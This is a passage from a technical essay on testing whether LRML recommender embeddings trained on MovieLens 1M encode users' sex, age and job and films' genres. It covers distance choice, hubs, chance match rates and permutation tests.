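The choice of distance can change the result for the same model. Pair 3's vector is short, so by Euclidean distance pair 2 is closer to pair 1 (0.10) than to pair 3 (0.32). Pair 3's nearest neighbour also changes to pair 1, and the category match rate falls from 80% to 40%.

For some models, cosine similarity has a more basic problem. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studied matrix factorisation, in which a user's score for an item is the dot product of their embeddings, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The model is *X* ≈ *XAB*ᵀ, where *X* is the table of zeros and ones, the rows of *XA* are the user embeddings and the rows of *B* are the item embeddings.

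Now take any diagonal matrix *D* with no zeros on its diagonal. Replace *A* with *AD*, which multiplies each position in the user embeddings by some number, and replace *B* with *BD*⁻¹, which divides the same position in the item embeddings by that number. The two changes cancel:

(*AD*)(*BD*⁻¹)ᵀ = *ADD*⁻¹*B*ᵀ = *AB*ᵀ.

Every prediction stays the same, but the angles between items don't. Here is one user with two films.

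| Numbers in *D* | User | Film 1 | Film 2 | User's scores | Cosine between films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| ⅓, 1 | (0.67, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| 3, 1 | (6, 1) | (0.33, 1) | (0.33, −1) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

Whether training settles on one of these rows depends on the penalty it uses to discourage large numbers. One common penalty, λ‖*AB*ᵀ‖², depends only on the product *AB*ᵀ, so it is the same for every *D* and the cosines are arbitrary. In the extreme case where each embedding has as many numbers as there are items, Steck and colleagues found a *D* that makes the similarity between any two different items exactly zero.

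Another common penalty is λ(‖*XA*‖² + ‖*B*‖²), which applies to the users and items separately. In the table, the squared numbers add up to 9 in the first row, about 21 in the second and about 39 in the third, so this penalty does distinguish between them. Steck and colleagues showed that its solution is unique except for rotations, which don't affect cosines. They left open whether these unique cosines are the most meaningful.

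They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. With the first penalty, three reasonable choices of *D* produced very different similarities between items. They recommend training on cosine similarity directly, or computing it from the model's predictions instead of its embeddings.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the point to any invertible linear transformation, which preserves the information in a set of vectors but can change the cosines between them. A model's vectors could therefore fully encode an attribute even if nearest neighbours don't match on it.

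### Bouhsine's reply

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result but attributes it to the training method. If training forces every item embedding to have length 1, then dividing its positions by different numbers will usually change its length, so the rescaled solution is not allowed. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance also give the same nearest neighbours in this case, because 1 − cos θ equals half the squared distance between two vectors of length 1.

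Normalising vectors after training does not help, because cosine similarity already ignores length. Scaling the film vectors in the table to length 1 leaves their cosines at 0, 0.8 and −0.8.

Bouhsine's proof has a gap. It requires a sum of terms to be zero for every item and concludes that each term must be zero, but positive and negative terms can cancel. For example, rescaling the items (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) to (0.866, 0.5) and (0.866, −0.5) keeps both lengths at 1 but changes their cosine from 0 to 0.5. This works only because the two items have identical squared entries. That is very unlikely with thousands of items in varied positions, so his conclusion should hold in practice.

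### Does either argument apply to LRML?

Steck and colleagues' proof does not apply to LRML, because LRML's score, ‖*p* + *r* − *q*‖², subtracts the item from the user instead of multiplying them. Stretching the users along one axis and shrinking the items along it would change the distances and therefore the loss. Steck and colleagues expect a similar problem in deep models but did not prove it.

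Bouhsine's reply doesn't cover LRML either. His argument applies only to embeddings with a length of exactly 1, but LRML's bound allows shorter ones. More importantly, the bound does not apply to the relation vectors, which are what Tay and colleagues compared. Cosine and Euclidean distance can therefore give different neighbours, as they do in the five-pair example. Cosine similarity also ignores how far a relation vector moves the user. The vectors (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4) have a cosine similarity of 1, but the second moves the user twice as far.

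LRML may have a looser version of the problem. Its attention weights sum to 1, so adding the same vector *c* to every memory slice adds *c* to every relation vector. Adding *c* to every item embedding as well would leave *p* + *r* − *q* unchanged if the attention weights stayed the same, but the cosines between relation vectors would change. For example, the cosine similarity of (0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.1) rises from 0.38 to 0.88 when (0.5, 0.5) is added to both.

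In the real model, moving the items would change the attention weights, and the bound on the items' length limits how far they can move. So training restricts *c* to some extent, though it's hard to say how tightly. Subtracting the average relation vector before computing the cosines would remove the effect, and Euclidean distance is not affected. If the match rates were similar under all three measures, the choice of distance would not be a serious concern.

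### More than one neighbour

Tay and colleagues used only the nearest neighbour, but researchers often use the *k* nearest. In *Item2Vec*, Barkan and Koenigstein (2016) trained a model on 9 million records of which artists people played, then predicted each artist's genre by a majority vote of the eight nearest artists. The vote matched the catalogue's genre for 86.4% of the 2,500 most popular artists, but for only 68% of a set of 10,000 artists with fewer than 15 listeners each. Some of the mismatches were errors in the catalogue, which listed the rapper DMX as R&B and soul, for example, although his neighbours were hip hop artists.

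Changing *k* between 6 and 16 made no significant difference to their results. But the accuracy of a vote among several neighbours is not comparable with the match rate for one. Suppose that an attribute has two values and each neighbour matches 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of nine neighbours is then right about 73% of the time. Averaging the share of matching neighbours avoids this problem, since the expected average is 60% for any *k*.

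### Hubs

Some points are the nearest neighbour of many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call these points hubs and count how many times each point appears among the *k* nearest neighbours of the other points. The average count is always *k*, but a few points can have very high counts while many others have none. In the five-pair example with *k* = 1, pair 2 has a count of two and pair 1 a count of zero.

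Hubs, which are points that appear among the nearest neighbours of many others, become more common as the number of dimensions grows. Radovanović and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from a normal distribution and counted how often each appeared among the nearest neighbours of the others. They then measured the skewness of these counts, which is zero when their distribution is symmetrical and large when a few points have very high counts. With Euclidean distance, the skewness was 0.1 in three dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

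*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains that in 300 dimensions, most distances between random points are around 25 and none are below 20. When all distances are this similar, a point slightly closer to the centre than the rest becomes the nearest neighbour of many others, even though it is far from all of them. A little noise can also change which point is nearest.

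Hubs occur in real data too. *GICDM* (2026) examined the vectors that several image models assign to photographs. Even in the least affected case, the top 1% of images appeared in lists of the five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as average, and 10% of images never appeared.

LRML's relation vectors have 100 numbers each, but every vector is a weighted average of the same slices, so with 20 slices they can vary in at most 19 independent directions. Radovanović and colleagues found that hubs depend more on this kind of intrinsic dimension than on how many numbers each vector contains. LRML should therefore behave more like the 20-dimensional case than the 100-dimensional one.

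Cosine similarity may reduce hubs further. In a simulation in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023), scaling random vectors to length 1 cut the skewness from 11.62 to 0.37. But the effect depends on the data. Radovanović and colleagues measured a skewness of 8.8 for 2,000 film reviews compared by cosine.

A single hub can change a match rate. Suppose one test pair is the nearest neighbour of 300 of the 6,040 pairs, and 70% of those 300 belong to men. Then 210 of them match on sex if the hub's user is a man, but only 90 if the user is a woman. That one person's sex would change the overall match rate by two percentage points. Publishing how often each pair is a nearest neighbour would show whether LRML has such hubs, and recomputing the match rates without the most frequent neighbours would show how much they affect the rates.

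Radovanović and colleagues reduced the harm from hubs in another way. When they predicted labels by a vote of neighbours, they gave less weight to points whose labels often differed from those of the points around them, and this improved accuracy. They calculated the weights from training data only. Applying the weights to the same pairs used to calculate them would inflate a match rate, because the labels would help decide how much each neighbour counts.

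## Calculating how often attributes match by chance

LRML's nearest neighbours had the same sex 65.73% of the time. But most MovieLens users are men, so two users picked at random will usually have the same sex. The chance match rate is the match rate expected from neighbours drawn without regard to the attribute. Subtracting it from the observed match rate gives the excess, in percentage points.

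### One in the number of categories

Dividing 1 by the number of categories gives only a rough estimate of how often guesses match by chance. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) treats sex, age and job in MovieLens 1M as classification problems with two, seven and 21 categories, so the estimates are 50%, 14.3% and 4.8%. By that standard, LRML would beat chance by 15.7 percentage points on sex, 11.5 on age and 15.3 on job.

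The shortcut is right only when every category is equally common. Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, describe MovieLens 1M as having many more men than women and an age distribution skewed towards young adults. They also studied Last.fm listeners who had given their exact ages, which let the researchers form seven age groups of roughly equal size. Two random listeners would then share a group about one time in seven. MovieLens users chose from fixed age bands, so their ages can't be regrouped this way.

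Classifiers raise the same issue. *EXTRACT* (2023) reports 73% accuracy in predicting MovieLens users' sex from their embeddings, against a baseline of 50%. That baseline is fair if the test set contained as many women as men. But women make up only 28.3% of all users, according to *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (2021), so always guessing "man" would be right 71.7% of the time. The best accuracy for sex in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* was 76.4%, which is 26.4 points above 50% but only 4.7 above 71.7%.

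### The sum of squared shares

Let *p*ᵥ be the share of users with value *v*. One random user has that value with probability *p*ᵥ, and so does a second, so both have it with probability *p*ᵥ². Adding up all the values gives the chance match rate:

*C* = Σ *p*ᵥ².

Of the users, 28.3% are women and 71.7% are men. Two random users are therefore both women 8.0% of the time (0.283²) and both men 51.4% of the time (0.717²), so their sex matches 59.4% of the time. Tay and colleagues give 59.43%, which agrees to within the rounding of 28.3%.

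The formula also shows how far the shortcut is off. With *c* categories,

Σ *p*ᵥ² = 1/*c* + Σ (*p*ᵥ − 1/*c*)².

The last term can't be negative, so the chance match rate is never below 1/*c*, and it rises as the shares become more uneven. For sex, the last term is 2 × 0.217², or 9.4 percentage points.

The chance match rate also cannot exceed the share of the most common category, because each *p*ᵥ² is at most *p*ᵥ times the largest share, and the *p*ᵥ add up to 1. Always guessing the most common value is therefore at least as accurate as copying a random person's. LRML's 65.73% for sex falls between the two, so copying the nearest neighbour's sex is more accurate than copying a random user's but less accurate than always answering "man". The vectors may still be correlated with sex, but this method would not help someone guess it.

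### A pair cannot be its own neighbour

The formula needs a small correction, because it allows the same user to be drawn twice. If *n*ᵥ of the *n* users have value *v*, a user with that value has only *n*ᵥ − 1 possible matches among the other *n* − 1 users. The exact rate is

Σ *n*ᵥ(*n*ᵥ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)) = *C* − (1 − *C*)/(*n* − 1).

With 6,040 users, the correction for sex is 0.007 percentage points, which is too small to matter. But the correction is large for the five made-up pairs used earlier to explain nearest neighbours.

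| Attribute | Sum of squared shares | Corrected chance rate | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 44% | 30% | 60% |
| Job | 36% | 20% | 40% |
| Sex | 52% | 40% | 20% |
| Category | 36% | 20% | 80% |

The correction would also matter in MovieLens 1M if a researcher compared only the viewers of one obscure film.

An attribute that cannot affect anyone's taste is a useful check on the whole calculation. Neophytou and colleagues used the last digit of the user's ID number as a control when they studied how recommendation quality varies between groups, and found no significant differences. The same control would work for a match test. MovieLens 1M numbers its users from 1 to 6,040, so 604 users share each last digit and the chance match rate is 603/6,039, or 9.99%. A match rate of 15% would point to a mistake, such as counting a user as their own neighbour.

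### The published chance rates

| Attribute | One in the number of categories | Chance rate from Tay and colleagues | LRML's match rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 14.3% | 22.17% | 25.81% | 3.64 |
| Job | 4.8% | 13.71% | 20.06% | 6.35 |
| Sex | 50% | 59.43% | 65.73% | 6.30 |
| Film category | 5.6% | 43.87% | 51.19% | 7.32 |
| Category and job together | 0.3% | 5.56% | 15.07% | 9.51 |

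Tay and colleagues explain that the chance of a match depends on how the attribute is distributed, but they give no formula. The figure for sex fits the sum of the squared shares of users of each sex, and anyone with the user file can check the figures for age and job in the same way.

The chance match rate for job is quick to check because it can't exceed the share of users who have the most common job. A rate of 13.71% for randomly drawn users is possible only if at least 828 of the 6,040 users have the same job.

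If the 13.71% chance rate for job is too high, the excess for job is too low by the same number of points, and correcting it would strengthen the evidence that LRML encodes jobs. If the true rate were below 12.74%, job would have a larger excess than film category.

One of the 21 job codes stands for "other or not specified". Two people with this code count as a match even if one is a chef and the other a pilot. If 10% of users had chosen it, they would add one percentage point to the chance match rate without necessarily having anything in common. Neophytou and colleagues left people with missing answers out of their significance tests. A match test could also leave out people with this code, as long as it excludes them from both the match rate and the chance rate.

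Merging categories raises the probability that two people match by chance. If two age bands have shares *p* and *q*, merging them adds 2*pq*, because a person from one band now matches a person from the other. *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* (Vassøy, Kille and Langseth, 2026) reduced age in MovieLens 1M to two groups, the smaller with 23.6% of users. Two random users fall in the same group 63.9% of the time, compared with the published 22.17% for seven bands.

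Classifier accuracy rises for the same reason. In *Predicting user demographics based on interest analysis*, Shafiloo, Kaedi and Pourmiri (2021) predicted people's ages from the kinds of films they had rated. Their best accuracy rose from 41% with seven age bands to 65% with three, but blind guessing would also have become more accurate.

### Counting users or counting ratings

Each user appears once in LRML's test set, so the chance match rate for age, job and sex should use each group's share of users. A test on all million ratings would need each group's share of ratings instead, because someone with 500 ratings would count 25 times as much as someone with 20.

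The difference can be large compared with LRML's excesses. If men rated 20% more films than women on average, women would account for 24.8% of the ratings, and the chance match rate for sex would rise from 59.4% to 62.8%. A researcher who tested all ratings but calculated the chance rate from users would then report 3.3 points of false excess, more than half of LRML's excess.

Demographic groups differ in how much they use a recommender. In the Last.fm data, Neophytou and colleagues found that 16% of men and 11% of women were in the heaviest of seven usage groups.

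The mix also depends on the kind of film. *A Fairness-aware Hybrid Recommender System* (2018) reports the average number of MovieLens ratings per user for two genres with very different audiences. The last two columns below assume that 28.3% of these users were women.

| Genre | Ratings per woman | Ratings per man | Women's share of ratings | Chance match on sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 54.67 | 36.97 | 36.9% | 53.5% |
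| Science fiction | 31.19 | 50.46 | 19.6% | 68.5% |

So two random science fiction ratings are much more likely to come from people of the same sex than two random romance ratings are. The overall rate of 59.4% would be the wrong baseline for an analysis that covered only one genre.

For film attributes, the weighting matters even with one pair per user, because popular films appear in many pairs. Shafiloo and colleagues found that 202 of the 3,883 films in the MovieLens 1M catalogue, about 5%, had received 30% of all ratings. As an extreme case, suppose that all the popular films were action films and only a tenth of the others were. Action would make up about 14.5% of the catalogue but 37% of the ratings. If the only categories were "action" and "not action", two films drawn at random from the catalogue would match 75.2% of the time, while the films in two random ratings would match 53.4%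 of the time.

Sampling from all ratings would not quite suit LRML either, because its test set contains each user's last film and so may have a different mix of genres from the whole log. Shafiloo and colleagues found that about half of users' first ratings went to popular films and that this share fell as users rated more films. The calculation should use the films in the 6,040 test pairs, counting a film each time it appears. If the researcher skips neighbours with the same film, the random draws should also skip same-film pairs.

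### Films with several genres

The sum of squared shares requires every film to belong to exactly one category, so it doesn't work for films with several genres. These are the first five films in GroupLens' file.

| Film | Genres |
|---|---|
| *Toy Story* | Animation, children's, comedy |
| *Jumanji* | Adventure, children's, fantasy |
| *Grumpier Old Men* | Comedy, romance |
| *Waiting to Exhale* | Comedy, drama |
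| *Father of the Bride Part II* | Comedy |

Five films form ten pairs. If sharing one genre is enough for a match, seven of the ten pairs match, so the chance rate is 70%. If the first genre listed has to be the same, three match, and the rate is 30%. If all the genres have to be the same, none match.

*Learning with linear mixed model for group recommendation systems* (2022) handles multiple genres differently, by entering each film once under each of its genres. The five films become 11 entries, and two random entries from different films have the same genre 14.9% of the time.

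The sum of squared shares still works when a match means having the same first listed genre. It also works when a match means having identical genres, if each combination counts as its own category, so "comedy, romance" and "comedy, drama" are different categories. It fails when one shared genre is enough for a match, because the films don't fall into separate groups. *Toy Story* matches both *Jumanji* and *Grumpier Old Men*, but those two have no genre in common. For these five films, the squared shares of the seven genres add up to 100%, although three of the ten pairs don't match.

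The remedy is to count the matching pairs directly. The search for nearest neighbours already compares every pairing in LRML's test set, so counting the matches adds little computation.

Tay and colleagues probably counted any shared genre as a match, judging by their published chance rate of 43.87%. If they had required identical genres, a single combination would have to cover at least 43.87% of the test pairs, which seems unlikely with 18 genres to combine. If they had compared only the first genre listed, one genre would have to come first in at least 43.87% of the pairs, which is more plausible but still a large share. Counting any shared genre doesn't require any one genre or combination to be that common.

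### Matching on two attributes at once

If category and job were independent, meaning that every job had the same mix of film categories, the chance of matching on both would be the product of the two chance rates, 43.87% × 13.71%, or 6.0%. Tay and colleagues report 5.56%.

The general method is to treat each combination, such as "lawyer, comedy", as one category, then square each category's share and add up the squares. A link between the two attributes often raises the result. If every film is treated as either romance or science fiction, the figures above imply that two random ratings match on both sex and genre 30.8% of the time, compared with 29.9% if sex and genre were independent.

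A link between two attributes can also lower the rate. Suppose 90% of users are programmers and 90% of the films in the test set are thrillers. If the two are independent, random pairs match on both 67.2% of the time. But if everyone who isn't a programmer watches a thriller, then 80% of cases are programmers watching thrillers, 10% are programmers watching something else, and 10% are non-programmers watching thrillers, so the rate is 66%. Something similar could explain why 5.56% is slightly below 6.0%, though Tay and colleagues may have estimated the joint rate in a different way.

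The product becomes less reliable with more attributes. Multiplying the published chance rates for age, sex and job gives 1.8%, but age and job are plainly linked, since the job codes include "K-12 student" and "retired". When *EXTRACT* grouped MovieLens users by all three attributes, it found users in only 241 of the 294 possible combinations.

Category and job matches are much further from independent among LRML's nearest neighbours. If they were independent, the observed match rates would give a joint rate of 51.19% × 20.06%, or 10.3%, but 15.07% of neighbours matched on both. The correlation between the two kinds of match is about 0.24. Subtracting the joint rate from each single rate divides the neighbours into four groups.

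| | By chance | LRML | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category and job match | 5.56% | 15.07% | +9.51 |
| Only category matches | 38.31% | 36.12% | −2.19 |
| Only job matches | 8.15% | 4.99% | −3.16 |
| Neither matches | 47.98% | 43.82% | −4.16 |

All of the excess is in the first row. When a neighbour's film was in a different category, its user was less likely than chance to have the same job. If LRML placed people with the same job close together regardless of the film, the third row should have gone up.

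One explanation is that LRML encodes combinations of attributes, grouping programmers who watch thrillers but not programmers in general. This would fit the matches Tay and colleagues noticed when they inspected the pairs by hand.

Another possible explanation is the mixture suggested earlier, in which some neighbours are very close and others are nearly random. Suppose half of the neighbours match on each attribute 60% of the time, the other half match on each 20% of the time, and the two attributes are unrelated within each half. Each attribute then matches 40% of the time overall, so the product is 16%, but both match 20% of the time. The mixture therefore produces dependence without any special link between jobs and genres. However, it does not easily explain the third row. Even if 10% of neighbours always matched on both attributes and the rest were random, the rate for job alone would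 only fall from 8.15% to about 7.3%, well above the observed 4.99%.

A third possibility is that the published chance rate for job is too high. If job and category were independent, a true chance rate of about 8.9% for job would make the expected figure in the third row 4.99%, the same as LRML's result. The shortfall would then come from an error in the baseline. Counting how many users in the user file have each job would settle this more easily than analysing the model.

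### Which attribute is strongest?

Among the single attributes, film category has the largest excess over chance, at 7.32 points. But excesses are not directly comparable across attributes, because the chance rates differ. Chance is 59% for sex, so its match rate can exceed chance by at most 40.57 points, while chance is 14% for job, which allows an excess of up to 86.29 points.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two people who sort the same cases into categories, allows for this by dividing the excess by the room above chance:

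(match rate − chance match rate) / (100% − chance match rate).

A result of 0% means that neighbours match as often as they would by chance, and 100% means that every neighbour matches. For sex, LRML's result is 6.30/40.57, or 15.5%. Its observed match rate is what we would expect if 15.5% of the neighbours were certain to match and the rest were drawn at random.

A researcher could also divide the match rate by the chance rate to see how many times more common matches are than they would be by chance.

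| Attribute | Excess in points | Share of the room above chance | Match rate divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.64 | 4.7% | 1.16 |
| Job | 6.35 | 7.4% | 1.46 |
| Sex | 6.30 | 15.5% | 1.11 |
| Film category | 7.32 | 13.0% | 1.17 |
| Category and job together | 9.51 | 10.1% | 2.71 |

Each scale ranks a different single attribute first. Category (genre) has the largest gain over chance in percentage points, sex has the largest gain as a share of the gap between chance and 100%, and job has the highest ratio to chance. Sex has the lowest ratio because its chance match rate is already 59.43%, which can't double. So "LRML encodes genre most strongly" is true only in percentage points. Age is weak on all three scales.

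The kappa-style figure is the most sensible of the three for comparing attributes with different numbers of categories, but it assumes that a match rate of 100% is possible. In the five-pair example, the only writer can't match anyone on job, so the highest possible rate is 80%. Using 80% as the maximum changes the result for job from 20/80, or 25%, to 20/60, or 33%. With 6,040 users, this hardly matters for sex, but it could matter for fine combinations of attributes, where some groups may have only one member.

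An error in the chance rate for job could also change this ranking. Job would rank above category if its true chance rate were below about 8.1%. To rank above sex, it would need a rate below about 5.4%, which is close to the minimum possible with 21 jobs.

### When the neighbours are not a typical sample

The calculations so far assume that the neighbours have the same mix of attributes as the pairs. Hubs can break this assumption. If most of them are men, for example, the match rate for sex can rise even if the model has no information about sex.

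Network researchers have a measure that takes this into account. If an arrow runs from each pair to its nearest neighbour, the arrows form a network. The assortativity coefficient measures how far the arrows tend to connect pairs with the same attribute value:

*r* = (*M* − Σ *a*ᵥ*b*ᵥ) / (1 − Σ *a*ᵥ*b*ᵥ).

Here *M* is the match rate, *a*ᵥ is the share of arrows that start at value *v*, and *b*ᵥ is the share that end there. Cohen's kappa has the same form, but *a*ᵥ and *b*ᵥ are the shares of items that each of two raters puts in category *v*. When the two sets of shares are equal, Σ *a*ᵥ*b*ᵥ is the sum of squared shares, and *r* is the kappa-style figure in the table above.

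In the five-pair example, comedies make up 40% of the pairs but 60% of the nearest neighbours, because pair 2 is the nearest neighbour of two others and the thriller is the nearest neighbour of none. The chance rate for category is therefore 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 40%, instead of the 36% from the sum of squared shares. With a match rate of 80%, *r* is 0.67.

For LRML, if 75% of the nearest neighbours were men, compared with 71.7% of users, the chance match rate for sex would be 60.9% and the excess would shrink by about 1.4 percentage points. If 86% were men, the excess would disappear, but an imbalance that large would require very strong hubs. Tay and colleagues did not report the share of men among the neighbours, which can be found by counting the neighbour list.

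## Testing whether the excess is larger than noise

Tay and colleagues calculated the chance match rates to judge whether their results were significant, but they ran no significance test. If neighbours were drawn at random, the share matching on age would average 22.17% but vary a little from draw to draw. To rule out luck, a researcher has to compare the excess with the usual size of this variation.

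### A first calculation

The standard error of a match rate is the typical size of its random deviation from the expected value. If *N* pairs each match independently with probability *C*, the standard error is √(*C*(1 − *C*)/*N*). For age, this is √(0.2217 × 0.7783 / 6,040), or 0.53 percentage points, so the excess of 3.64 points is almost seven standard errors. Chance alone would produce an excess that large less than once in 100 billion tries.

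| Attribute | Excess in points | Standard error | Excess in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.64 | 0.53 | 6.8 |
| Job | 6.35 | 0.44 | 14.3 |
| Sex | 6.30 | 0.63 | 10.0 |
| Film category | 7.32 | 0.64 | 11.5 |
| Category and job together | 9.51 | 0.29 | 32.3 |

This assumes that the match rates cover all 6,040 test pairs. If Tay and colleagues kept only the most similar pairs, the standard errors are larger. With fewer than about 520 pairs, the excess for age would be less than two standard errors, the usual threshold for significance.

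The calculation also assumes that the matches are independent, and they aren't. When two pairs are each other's nearest neighbour, a match for one is automatically a match for the other. In the earlier example with five made-up pairs, pairs 2 and 3 are mutual neighbours, as are pairs 4 and 5, so only three of the five comparisons are distinct. Many pairs can also share one neighbour, so a single person's age or job can affect all of their matches.

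### The Schilling-Henze test

Statisticians solved this problem in the 1980s while working on the more general question of whether two sets of points come from the same distribution. Schilling (1986), in *Multivariate Two-Sample Tests Based on Nearest Neighbors*, proposed pooling the two sets and counting how often a point's nearest neighbours come from its own set. If the distributions differ, each set will be denser than the other in some regions, and its points there will tend to have neighbours from their own set. The review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) describes this as probably the best-known nearest-neighbour test.

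With *N* points and *k* neighbours each, the statistic is

*T* = (1/*Nk*) Σ *I*ᵢ(*r*),

where *I*ᵢ(*r*) is 1 if point *i* has the same label as its *r*-th nearest neighbour and 0 if not, and the sum covers every point and its first *k* neighbours. With *k* = 1, this is the match rate. If the labels have nothing to do with the points, its expected value is the chance match rate, corrected so that no point can be its own neighbour.

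Schilling tried the test on measurements of two similar species of iris, with 50 flowers of each. Using only sepal length and width, he found that 60% of the flowers' three nearest neighbours were of the same species as the flower itself, 2.7 standard errors above chance. With ten neighbours, the share was 61.5%, or 5.5 standard errors above chance.

Schilling proved that *T* approaches a normal distribution in large samples, whatever distribution the points come from, and so did Henze (1988) in *A Multivariate Two-Sample Test*. Henze's proof also covers more than two groups, which the test needs for age and job.

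### How shared neighbours widen the error

Chen (2016), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection Based on Nearest Neighbors*, gives the exact variance for two groups when the neighbours stay fixed and the labels are shuffled. With one neighbour each and many points, the variance of the match rate is approximately

[4*p*²*q*²(1 + *m*) + *pq*(*p* − *q*)²*s*] / *N*.

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of the two groups, *m* is the share of points that are mutual neighbours, and *s* is the average number of other points that have the same nearest neighbour as a given point. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

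For two groups of equal size, the second term is zero and only mutual neighbours matter. By Schilling's figures, *m* falls from about two thirds in one dimension to a half in very many dimensions, so the standard error is 22% to 29% larger than the simple formula gives. If a researcher uses the simple formula and sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the actual risk is 9% or 10%. Rolke and López (2010), in *A Test for Equality of Distributions in High Dimensions*, found a lower rate of about 5.5% in one-dimensional simulations, but they counted matches for only one of the two groups, which reduces the effect.

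Women make up 28.3% of MovieLens 1M users, so the second term matters for sex. If *m* is 0.5 and *s* is 1, as in Schilling's limit for many dimensions, the standard error is 0.69 points and LRML's excess is 9.2 standard errors. Hubs would raise *s*. A pair that was the nearest neighbour of 300 others would add about 15 to *s*, which would raise the standard error to 1.2 points and reduce the excess to 5.3 standard errors. For the excess to fall to two standard errors, *s* would have to be around 150, which would require a hub that was the nearest neighbour of about 950 other pairs.

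For age and job, *Graph-Based Tests for Multivariate Covariate Balance Under Multi-Valued Treatments* (Dunipace, 2022) gives exact formulas for any number of groups, based on each group's share and the neighbour list. But without strong hubs, mutual neighbours alone can't explain the result for age. Even if all neighbours were mutual, 3,020 separate comparisons would remain, and the excess would be 4.8 standard errors.

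### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test gets the same information without a formula or the assumption of a normal distribution.

1. Find each pair's nearest neighbour and keep this list fixed.
2. Calculate the match rate with the real labels.
3. Shuffle the labels at random, so that each label occurs as often as before but belongs to someone else.
4. Calculate the match rate again from the same list of neighbours.
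5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say *B* = 10,000.
6. Count the shuffles, *b*, whose match rate is at least as high as the real one. The p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1).

The p-value is the probability of a match rate at least this high if the labels have nothing to do with the vectors. In that case the real labelling is one more random arrangement, so step 6 adds 1 to both numbers. With 10,000 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.0001.

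Cabaña, Estrada and colleagues (2016) point out in *Permutation tests in the two-sample problem for functional data* that finding the neighbours is the slow part and has to be done only once. For LRML, each shuffle then takes only 6,040 label comparisons.

The test also works with cosine similarity, or any other way of choosing neighbours that ignores the labels. The relation vectors don't have to be independent either, which is useful because LRML learns them together.

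With only five made-up pairs, we can try every arrangement of the categories by hand. The pairs' nearest neighbours are 1→2, 2→3, 3→2, 4→5 and 5→4, and their categories, in order, are thriller, comedy, comedy, drama and drama. Four of the five pairs have the same category as their nearest neighbour. A set of one thriller, two comedies and two dramas has 30 possible arrangements.

| Matches | Arrangements |
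|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 |

The average is one match in five, which agrees with the corrected chance rate of 20%. Two of the 30 arrangements have four matches, so the p-value is 6.7%. If the five matches were independent, the probability of at least four would be only 0.7%. Ignoring the mutual neighbours would make the p-value ten times too small.

### Shuffle users and films, not rows

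Even 6.7% is too low, because pairs 2 and 3 both contain film B. Shuffling categories between pairs can label film B a comedy in one row and a drama in the other, which is impossible. The test should instead shuffle categories between the four films, so that film B has the same category in both rows.

There are then only 12 arrangements. Pairs 2 and 3 match in all of them, so the expected match rate rises from 20% to 50%. Two of the 12 arrangements have four matches, so the p-value is 16.7%. LRML's category result needs the same precaution because many of its test pairs share a film.

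User attributes should likewise be shuffled between users. In LRML's test set each user has only one pair, so shuffling users and shuffling rows are the same. In a test on all million ratings they would be very different. If half of the ratings had a nearest neighbour from the same user and the other half had a random one, the match rate for sex would be 79.7%. Shuffling row by row would give an expected rate of 59.4%, and so a false excess of 20 points. Shuffling by user would give all of a person's ratings the same attribute, so the expected rate would also be 79.7%, leaving no excess.

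For joint matches, the researcher also has to decide which attribute to shuffle. Shuffling only the jobs would give an expected joint rate of 51.19% × 13.71%, or 7.0%. LRML's joint rate of 15.07% is well above this, so its category matches alone don't explain the joint result.

### Restricted shuffles

A permutation test can give a small p-value for sex even if the model has only learned how many films people rate. Suppose half of the users are heavy raters, of whom 80% are men, and the other half are light raters, of whom 60% are men. Suppose also that the model groups users only by whether they are heavy or light raters, and is otherwise random. Neighbours then match on sex 68% of the time among heavy raters and 52% among light raters. That is 60% overall, compared with 58% by chance. With 6,040 pairs, the two-point excess is almost three standard errors.

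A restricted shuffle swaps labels only between similar users or films. In this example, it would shuffle the sex labels among heavy raters and, separately, among light raters. The expected match rate would then be 60%, leaving no excess.

| Shuffle | What an excess would show |
|---|---|
| Jobs among all users | The vectors are related to job in some way |
| Jobs among users with similar numbers of ratings | The relation goes beyond how active people are |
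| Jobs among users whose test films have the same genre | The relation goes beyond the genre of the film in the pair |
| Genres among all films | The vectors are related to genre in some way |
| Genres among films of similar popularity | The relation goes beyond popularity |

The groups must be narrow enough that their members are similar, but large enough that labels can be shuffled within them. If every user were in a separate group, no label could move and the p-value would always be 1.

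A restricted shuffle also tests a narrower claim, that the excess remains when a variable such as activity is held constant. If the excess for sex vanished in that test, the result would show that the correlation came from activity, but the vectors would still be correlated with sex, and an outsider might still be able to exploit that. For LRML, the natural first checks are to shuffle jobs within bands of activity and genres within bands of popularity.

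### What the test can miss

Schilling proved that, with enough data, his test will detect any fixed difference between two distributions. In a limited sample, the probability of detecting a real difference (the test's power) depends on the kind of difference, the number of neighbours and the number of dimensions.

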